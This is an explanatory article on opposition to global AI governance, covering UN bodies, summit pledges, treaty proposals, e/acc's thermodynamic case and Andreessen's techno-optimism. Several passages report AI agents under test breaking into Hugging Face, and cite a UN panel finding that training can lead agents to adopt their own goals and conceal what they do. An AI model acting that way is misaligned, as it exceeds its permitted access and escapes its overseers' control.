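# Opposition to global AI governance: accelerationist and national-sovereignty positions

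## What is being rejected, and on what grounds

Global AI governance means rules, bodies or agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that aim to cover most or all states, whether or not they are binding. Its opponents have little in common beyond rejecting it. They include the United States government under Donald Trump, a number of venture capitalists, an online movement that wants AI to progress as fast as possible, and defenders of national sovereignty in many countries. Some people who think advanced AI could kill on an enormous scale also oppose it, because they do not trust a world body to prevent this.

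At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump said in his speech that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct ..." to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The global AI bodies that exist today have no power over anyone, and those that would have power are still proposals.

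### What is on offer

One effort is a series of international summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, with Switzerland next. The summits produce government declarations that have no legal force and sometimes pledges from companies. The most demanding pledges, which are also unenforceable, came at Seoul in 2024. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to build or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. Several signatories have yet to publish the safety plans they promised, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The declaration from New Delhi in February 2026 leaves out frontier AI.

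The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, both created by a single General Assembly resolution in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives them modest powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, no more than two of them sharing a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular themes. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the evidence to governments but cannot tell them what to do about it.

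The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, in September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans can reliably control such agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. But the resolution gives the panel no authority to demand OpenAI's records or to order a change in how anyone trains a model.

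The second UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states came to its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by three legal scholars. The next session is in New York in May 2027. The meeting's output is a summary by the two chairs. In 2027 the chairs will also look for "common understandings" on priorities to inform a wider review of UN digital policy, during which the Assembly may reconsider both bodies. Neither body covers military AI. *Dialogue as Governance* found little common ground in the Geneva statements, though access to the technology was a recurring theme. The EU, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human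 rights.

So neither body can regulate a company or a state, and neither is meant to. The new mechanisms "do not aim to enforce a universal approach", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The Security Council could in principle go further, because it can adopt decisions that bind every member state. In September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, but that meeting was a briefing. Any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, can veto a binding resolution.

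The usual model for a stronger body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The inspectors enter under agreements those states have signed. The agency can report breaches to the Security Council but cannot force a government to comply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an IAEA-type body for AI at the New Delhi summit, reviving a proposal his company made in 2023. Under that proposal, an international authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how widely developers could deploy their systems. IAPS thought it unclear how such a body would work in practice. Much would depend on the founding treaty, because an agency that could inspect only by invitation would not be much stronger than the scientific panel.

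The most far-reaching proposals are for a binding treaty, and some would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. Its short statement did not specify who would enforce the ban. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a more detailed draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track advanced chips and restrict some kinds of research. States that signed it would have to accept controls inside their own data centres and laboratories.

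Other treaty ideas are narrower. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for an agreement that nations will not let AI build biological weapons. It would include a way to verify which models could do so and common standards for testing (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Such a treaty would bind only the states that ratify it. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considers genuinely binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Tech Policy Press, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*).

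### Two questions that sort the opponents

One question is whether advanced AI carries a catastrophic risk that calls for special restraint. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI, through misuse or by acting on its own, causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control or freedom. Special restraint means limits beyond the ordinary law on fraud, negligence or unsafe products, such as a licence requirement for training large models, or a halt. Someone may accept that the risk is real and still think restraint is the worse choice, because delay also harms people.

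Officials are also divided over catastrophic risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at the Security Council in 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The two remarks differ more in tone than in logic. The absence of a guarantee does not make a disaster likely, and the UN panel's brief does not predict a severe loss of control. But the brief also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable, and Kratsios's remark does not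 address that point.

Supporters of a global institution argue that it would manage that risk better than states would. An AI failure can spread beyond the country where it began, so each state depends on the care that others take. Opponents disagree for several reasons, not all of them compatible. Some argue that rivals would cheat or that hostile governments would write the rules. Some expect a global authority to be too weak to matter, others fear that it would be strong enough to abuse its power, and a few fear both.

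| Position | A catastrophic risk that calls for special restraint? | A global institution better than states? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists, above all the online movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc) | No. The danger is small or invented, and slowing down is worse | No. It would concentrate power and hold back progress |
| Techno-optimists, mostly venture capitalists | No. Technology in free markets solves more problems than it causes | No. Regulation mostly does harm, and worldwide regulation leaves nowhere to escape it |
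| The Trump administration | Mostly no, though in 2026 it agreed to an AI incident channel with China | No. It would burden American companies and give rivals a say over them |
| Sovereigntists | They need not answer | No. Authority over a people belongs to its own state |
| Risk-accepting sceptics | Yes | No. It would fail, or become a danger itself |

Every answer in the last column is no, so knowing that someone opposes global governance tells us little about what they think of AI. Their reasons determine what could change their mind. Better evidence that AI agents escape human control should worry an accelerationist whose case rests on the danger being small. A risk-accepting sceptic already believes the danger is real, and would want to see a reliable way to detect cheating on an agreement.

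Neither kind of evidence need persuade a sovereigntist, whose objection is about who has the right to decide and applies however dangerous AI turns out to be. *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, praised Kratsios's 2025 speech on these grounds, saying that the UN was not going to dictate American AI policy. Sovereigntists may well accept that AI poses risks. According to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that reducing AI's risks means above all keeping humans in control, and then that each state should decide on those controls nationally.

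Supporters of global governance also don't need a view on whether AI could end the world. A poor country may want a UN body on AI because it hopes for computing power, training and a say in decisions, which are much of what the Group of 77 has asked for.

Each row describes a type of position, and people can hold more than one. Trump administration officials, for example, make techno-optimist arguments about innovation and sovereigntist arguments about the UN.

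### Global rules and the alternatives to them

People who reject a global body may still want rules, and the alternatives differ in who is bound and who can refuse. A coalition of allies admits members by invitation, which keeps rivals out of the drafting but also leaves them unbound. A deal between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI, since they lead in it. Domestic law covers one state's territory, where existing courts and police can enforce it. It can also affect companies abroad, because those that want to sell in a large market have to follow its rules. Lamanauskas calls the result "national frameworks applied globally".

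The Trump administration objects to the global version and has made some use of the other three. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to coordinating with partners on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). The same week, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release.

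In September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. In November, the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both arrangements lack detail so far. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and neither government has explained how the November promise will work.

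Companies have also made proposals below the global level. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on AI safety in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI developers to agree among themselves on limits to how far superintelligence goes, with safeguards in place before each advance. Such an agreement would not require a treaty.

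Accelerationists and many techno-optimists also dislike most of these alternatives. They see a global rule as a domestic rule that applies to more countries, and they would oppose either. But a sovereigntist can consistently support a very strict domestic law, even a ban on superintelligence, provided that the national legislature passes it. Risk-accepting sceptics have the most reason to care about the choice between a coalition, a two-country deal and domestic law, because they think something has to be done.

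The categories overlap. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development, which would turn the rules of a group of major economies into something like global governance. Kratsios evidently sees the same possibility, since he told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A US–China treaty that the two powers pressed on everyone else would also be global in effect, whatever they called it. A smaller country worried about its sovereignty might well prefer a UN process, where it has a vote.

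UN votes are a poor guide to who opposes global AI governance and why. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States objected, but so did Britain and the European Union, which do not generally oppose AI regulation. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Russia had introduced the text, two months after telling the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI. These positions are consistent, because a forum where governments only talk takes no decisions away from them.

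## Effective accelerationism

The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), argued from physics that life, markets and machine intelligence are stages of one process. They held that no authority can steer this process well and that nobody should try to slow it.

### The movement, 2022 to 2026

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group around him at the University of Warwick, described capitalism as a force that runs by itself and remakes society as it speeds up. Land expected this process to change humanity too. The founders of e/acc kept his idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence but were more optimistic about the outcome.

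Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022, with a post from an account called Beff Jezos. The post's author later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and counts AI safety among its main causes. Several well-known technologists took up the label, including Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a techno-optimist manifesto in 2023.

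In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a chip company, Extropic. That month Fortune (2023) summarized the movement's view as the belief that pursuing progress almost regardless of the consequences is the only ethical course. The founders described a milder position. The New Atlantis reported that Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare but objected to letting fear guide technology.

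In an interview that the podcast Manifold released in July 2026, Verdon said that Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, so he invented a character who took the opposite extreme from the AI safety camp to pull opinion back. His long interviews are therefore a better guide to his views than his posts.

E/acc was never organised much beyond blog posts, group calls on Twitter and a tag in people's display names, and by 2026 little of that was left. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the movement "for the most part, dead" because AI became ordinary and enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart. A commenter on the post thought that e/acc had tied itself to Trump's movement and faded once it got the unregulated industry it wanted. Verdon partly agrees, telling Manifold, "We won, right? At least for now," and adding that the pendulum might be swinging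 back. He credits the movement with preventing over-regulation, which is hard to check because many companies and investors wanted the same thing.

In March 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin defended defensive accelerationism, which calls for more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon also plans to publish peer-reviewed papers with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. So e/acc survives mainly through Verdon's advocacy and through arguments that people repeat without using the name.

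### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and bayeslord set out the founding argument in July 2022, in a list of points titled *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. Heat spread evenly through a room has high entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sugar. Living things stay orderly by taking in free energy and giving off heat. This raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own. Physicists use the term "dissipation" for this conversion of free energy into waste heat.

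In the 2010s the physicist Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that dissipation could help explain how lifelike order arises. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh 2022) describes the reasoning. Particles that an outside source keeps shaking often have to cross an energy barrier to get from one arrangement to another, much as a ball has to get over a ridge to reach the next valley. Arrangements that happen to absorb energy well from this particular shaking can cross barriers that others cannot. Once across, they give the energy off as heat and no longer have it to cross back. The changes therefore run mostly one way, and the matter can end up looking as if someone had fitted it to its surroundings. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

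He described an example to Nautilus in 2020. He and his colleagues simulated a set of balls joined by springs that could unhook and reattach, and wiggled one spring at a fixed frequency. The network rearranged itself into one that absorbed energy better at that frequency.

The mathematics behind this is a ratio:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a certain path, and P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards. Q is the heat released along the path, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Releasing heat makes a change hard to undo, and if Q is ten times kT, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

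Verdon and bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy. The rest of their argument builds on that:

1. Self-copying things capture energy faster as they multiply, so evolution is a special case of the physical tendency.
2. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale. An animal that can learn finds new food without waiting for its species to evolve.
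3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents. In a market, resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
4. Such a system needs variety. Here the founders cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which they state as follows: the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it.
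5. Central control suppresses variety. It also depends on models simple enough for officials to understand, on information that degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and on the honesty of whoever is at the top.
6. People should therefore help the process along, by expanding civilisation's intelligence and energy use and by leaving markets to find uses for new technology.

Effective accelerationism's yardstick is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they harness and gives human beings no special place. The founders say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. In 2026 Verdon sounded less stark, saying he hoped for a symbiosis between people and machines.

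### What it implies for global rules

Step 5 rules out a global authority. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if the whole system fails when it does, and on this view a world AI regulator would be one. If its leaders made a mistake, or worse leaders replaced them, the effects would reach every country at once, and no country would remain outside the system to show the results of a different choice. When many developers compete, a company that makes a bad decision loses customers while its rivals carry on, and anyone can compare the results.

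Verdon also expects the wrong people to end up in charge, because concentrated power attracts those who want it. On Manifold he said that enforcement would have to reach "every ounce of compute", down to a person building a computer in a basement, and would mean banning whole branches of knowledge. In his view, whoever controlled the only powerful AI could then use it to manufacture public consent. He doesn't think a treaty between the United States and China would work, because both would secretly carry on developing AI. He wants AI capabilities spread widely enough that nobody can dominate anyone else, with open-source models as one means. He has proposed a "Second Amendment for AI", the subject of Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). By 2026 he was describing it as a right to own computing power for AI, by analogy with the American right to bear arms.

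This is an objection to power, so it applies to some proposals more than others. The UN's scientific panel is purely advisory, so nothing else would fail if it did. An inspectorate that could restrict deployment would be a single point of failure, as would a treaty banning superintelligence. The objection also covers some private agreements, such as the limits that OpenAI's leaders want AI developers to agree among themselves, which would reduce variety just as a law would. Verdon is as worried about one company winning as about a world government, and he accuses Anthropic of trying to build a single dominant AI.

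The founders would think a strict AI law in one country foolish, but their argument for variety gives them a reason to let countries try it. In a note to their own list, they looked forward to an "archipelago" of self-governing communities that would compete under different rules. Some of those communities would presumably choose caution.

### Problems with the physics

England's early work did encourage the founders' reading. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) argued that matter driven by an outside energy source should tend towards organised states that are exceptionally reliable at absorbing and dissipating energy. Scientific American quoted him as saying that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill".

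But the formula compares a path with its own reverse, while the founders' argument requires comparing different futures. A path can be very hard to reverse and still be much less likely than another from the same starting point. Marsh reports this objection and calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". He also cites a chemical reaction, simulated by England and two colleagues, that ended in states less able to absorb energy than the ones before. England told Nautilus that energy absorption sometimes grows and sometimes dies out. He had not yet managed to apply the theory rigorously to living cells, even on paper. The founders present the theory as settled, although England was still trying to establish it.

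The formula also does not determine how fast a change happens. If a change and its reversal both became a million times slower, the ratio between them would stay the same. Speed depends on the barriers to a change, which is the subject of kinetics. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and ordinary pressure, for example, yet diamonds do not noticeably turn into graphite. In a study of enzymes moving through a chemical gradient, *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems* (2022) concluded that kinetics and diffusion, not the rate of dissipation, determine the direction of movement. Faster dissipation is not always good for living things either. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) reported that some models of molecular motors, which move things around in cells, become less efficient as they are driven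 harder. Even if civilisation is bound to capture more energy, doing so twenty years later would not violate any law of physics.

Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, and people can reasonably resist a tendency. A reader who commented on the founders' list imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe", the founders' phrase for what e/acc should follow. Verdon often says the process is inevitable, in which case nobody needs to defend it. But he also fears that regulators, who are themselves a product of evolution, can stop it. If they can, people have a choice and need a reason other than physics to make it his way.

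Verdon now relies more on persistence than on entropy. He argues that anything that wants to last has to adapt, so the choice is to "accelerate or die". This is a better argument, since most people want something of themselves or their society to survive, but it doesn't settle what should survive. Stephen Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, raised with him the view of someone who wants humans to continue and doesn't think superior machines would make up for losing them. Verdon replied that evolution had given people that preference and that they should try to take a more impartial view. But evolution gave people most of their preferences, including any wish for civilisation to grow, so that origin is no reason to drop this one in particular.

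His own account also gives a reason to limit the pace. He said that a species dies out if it stands still, but loses its connection to what it was if it changes very quickly. If both are true, someone who cares about human survival should look for a tolerable speed, which may well be below the maximum.

The founders responded to the worry that machines with no inner life might replace humans by writing that such "zombie" minds would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. They gave no mechanism or evidence. Selection acts on what a system does and the resources it uses, so an unconscious machine that could do the same work on less power would win. Evolution did produce conscious animals, so consciousness is probably useful for something, but that shows only that it is useful in brains like ours. The founders also suggested that consciousness appears once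 intelligence passes some threshold, which is also a guess. It matters a great deal to anyone indifferent to whether the future is biological, because if it is wrong, the process could fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences.

### The case without the physics

The case for decentralisation does not depend on thermodynamics, so none of this affects it. The argument is that central authorities know less than the people they govern, that they can be captured, and that their mistakes spread to everyone. Someone who cares only about human welfare can accept all three claims.

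This form of the argument allows some regulation. Verdon told Manifold that he once wanted no centralisation and now thinks some balance is right. In his view, little information reaches the top, so the top should have little control. His model is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which as he sees it makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He thinks that no current proposal for AI has the right scope, and that having no regulation is best until people understand the technology better. But a treaty that capped the size of training runs would also be a single simple rule, so his objection to it has to be that governments would cheat or that the lost benefits would be too great, rather than that it is too complex.

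Decentralisation protects against failures that stay local. Competition corrects a company that sells a bad product, because customers leave and the company shrinks. It would not correct a developer whose model helped someone release an engineered pandemic, since the harm would spread beyond that developer's customers. Fisher's theorem has the same limit, because selection improves a population only if some of its members survive the failures. Verdon accepts something like this about governments, saying that countries cannot go through selection as companies do because it would be devastating for the people in them. That reasoning also applies to failures that affect the whole world.

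Hsu suggested a compromise that would allow as much variety as possible while keeping the risk of disaster as low as possible. Verdon rejected it, saying that breakthroughs are also rare and unpredictable, and that rules that prevent the worst surprises will also prevent the best ones. This objection has merit against broad restrictions. It is weaker against narrow ones, such as a ban on using AI to design pathogens, unless one thinks that the same experiments lead to both cures and weapons.

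Verdon's better reply is that defence can keep pace with attack. He argues that the remedy for a dangerous AI is a stronger one that protects hospitals, networks and power grids, and that this works best if capabilities are roughly equal. This defence depends on defenders getting access in time and on the systems staying under their owners' control. Verdon thinks today's models have little or no interest in their own survival, and that fear of AI tends to bring about what people fear. If the UN panel is right that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, having many competing developers would create many chances for that to happen, though a single authority that made the same mistake would have no rival to expose it.

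The case for decentralisation also assumes that power spreads out if governments leave AI alone, but Verdon's own complaints suggest otherwise. In 2026 he complained that only Anthropic had a model as capable as Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, and argued that things would have gone better if OpenAI and xAI had matched it. That concentration arose in a lightly regulated market. Training frontier models is expensive, and revenue from one leading model can fund the next. Someone who wants many competing developers may therefore need a government willing to break up or open up the largest ones, which is much more central control than e/acc was founded to accept.

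## Techno-optimism in venture capital

The best-known techno-optimist is Marc Andreessen, who co-created an early web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He agrees with effective accelerationism that nobody should slow AI down, and he lists the movement's two founders among his "patron saints", but he argues from economics rather than physics.

### Andreessen's two essays

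In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) predicted that AI would improve almost everything that human intelligence improves. Every child would have a patient tutor, every scientist would have an assistant, and faster productivity growth would raise wages. He rejected the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality, but accepted the fear that it will help bad people do bad things.

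In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave two main reasons for thinking that AI will not kill us. The first is that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Animals evolved to fight for survival, but AI did not, so in his view it has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". The second is that the fear is unscientific, because the people who warn of it offer no testable hypothesis and do not say what evidence would prove them wrong.

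Andreessen is right that an intelligent machine need not want to survive or dominate. But training AI agents to finish tasks can also give them something that works like a goal, and an agent that keeps finding ways around obstacles can do damage whether or not it is alive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were also code, not living things. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the venture capital firm Point Nine, complained that one short sentence of Andreessen's about what AI wants contained a remarkable number of questionable assumptions.

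Marc Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis about AI risk was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can test whether agents hide what they do, pursue goals that nobody gave them, or escape closed test environments, and the results could overturn the UN panel's conclusions about agents. None of this shows that AI will kill everyone, but the claim that AI will never have goals is also a prediction, and it looks less plausible than it did in 2023.

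Andreessen spent much of the rest of his answer on the people who worry about AI, calling the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult and saying that some of its experts are "paid to be doomers". Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought this was name-calling rather than an answer. He also pointed out that the essay is inconsistent, since it describes the AI tutor as "infinitely compassionate" early on but treats AI as mere code when discussing danger.

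Andreessen proposed dealing with misuse through existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He rejected a ban because, he argued, anyone can learn to build AI, so enforcement might take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". This is a good objection to banning AI altogether, but it is weaker against a treaty on the largest training runs, which would require inspections of big data centres rather than people's homes.

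Marc Andreessen considers a Chinese victory in AI the greatest danger. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to export it, and he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." On this view, a treaty that slowed both sides would be a mistake even if China kept it, because the West would give up the lead that is supposed to keep it safe. Andreessen also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, even though Chinese developers can download it too.

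In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) extends the argument to technology in general. He holds that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that markets use knowledge that central planners never have. He cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society. He also argues that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

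The manifesto lists its enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and unaccountable experts. He also describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Another enemy is the "Universal and Homogeneous State", the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's term for the single worldwide state in which he thought history would end. Andreessen's hostility to world government therefore does not depend on any claim about AI. The list is so broad that it includes risk management, which engineers practise on the aircraft and power stations he admires.

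### Do rules protect the largest companies?

Andreessen explains who wants AI regulation using a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers profited from selling illegal drink. Andreessen compares the Baptists to people who sincerely fear an AI disaster, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few large companies and kept everyone else out. He says that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right.

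Behind this lies an argument about costs, which runs as follows:

1. Complying with a rule takes lawyers, audits and paperwork, and much of that cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one.
2. A large firm can spread the cost more widely. A rule that costs $2 million a year would take a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million, but only 0.002% of the budget of a company that spends $100 billion.
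3. Large firms therefore have a reason to lobby for rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.
4. With fewer rivals, the survivors have less reason to improve their products or cut prices.
5. If one country makes this mistake, startups can move abroad, or foreign firms can overtake the protected ones. If every country adopts the same rules, there is nowhere to go.

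a16z has complained about capture since well before the AI debate, as a16z's *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014) shows. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, made steps 3 and 4 the centre of their politics. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, supplied step 1, pointing out that some startups have no lawyer on staff at all. None of these works takes step 5, but it follows from the others, and it is the reason to think a global rule worse than a national one.

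Research supports the early steps of the argument. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, by tracking the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of that effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

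Fixed compliance costs do not always burden the smallest firms most, though. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated that the share of their wage bill American employers spend on compliance peaks at around 500 employees and is lower for smaller and larger employers. Many American rules exempt small employers, which fits that pattern, and AI laws can do the same. California's 2025 law on frontier AI put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model is far below that line. A company that trains frontier models needs so much money for chips that the cost of a safety report will not determine whether it can compete.

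Andreessen's example of regulatory capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. He says large banks co-opted it and are now much larger. Small banks complained about the cost, and the founding of new banks almost stopped. But Adams and Gramlich, in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), estimated that at least 75% of that decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

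Firms can also use capture to weaken rules that the public interest calls for, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The theory of Baptists and bootleggers predicts that leading AI companies will want regulation. Anthropic does, but OpenAI fits the theory less well. It has called for international safety bodies, while its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to a campaign for light regulation.

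a16z's own policy also creates a difficulty for step 5. Ramaswamy and colleagues want the federal government, not the states, to lead on regulating AI models, so that startups have certainty nationwide. By the same reasoning, a startup that sells worldwide would find it cheaper to comply with one global rulebook than with dozens of national ones. a16z could reply that it wants a single light rulebook and that a global one would be strict. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the content of the rules, whereas Verdon objects to uniform rules of any content because nobody could compare them with an alternative. Supporters of global rules would reply that, for risks that cross borders, a country where developers can escape the rules is the problem rather than a remedy.

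### The comparison with nuclear power

Nuclear power is Andreessen's main historical example of fear holding back a good technology. In the manifesto he describes fission as a ready source of almost unlimited clean energy. He says the precautionary principle was invented to stop its large-scale use, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The principle holds, roughly, that uncertainty about a serious harm should not delay efforts to prevent it. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was an early concern.

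Fear of nuclear power has done harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, and estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

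*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as supervising workers on site. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation probably accounts for some of the supervision, but poor construction management was also a major factor.

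Demand also fell short. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, partly because they no longer needed the power. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), found that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States and even fell in some periods, notably in South Korea.

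South Korea built its nuclear reactors under IAEA inspection, so a global inspectorate can coexist with rapid growth in the technology it inspects. National regulators, utilities and voters were responsible for most of what Andreessen complains about. Accidents also caused much of the fear of nuclear power, so techno-optimists have their own reason to want strong precautions against a first AI disaster.

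### Money in the 2026 elections

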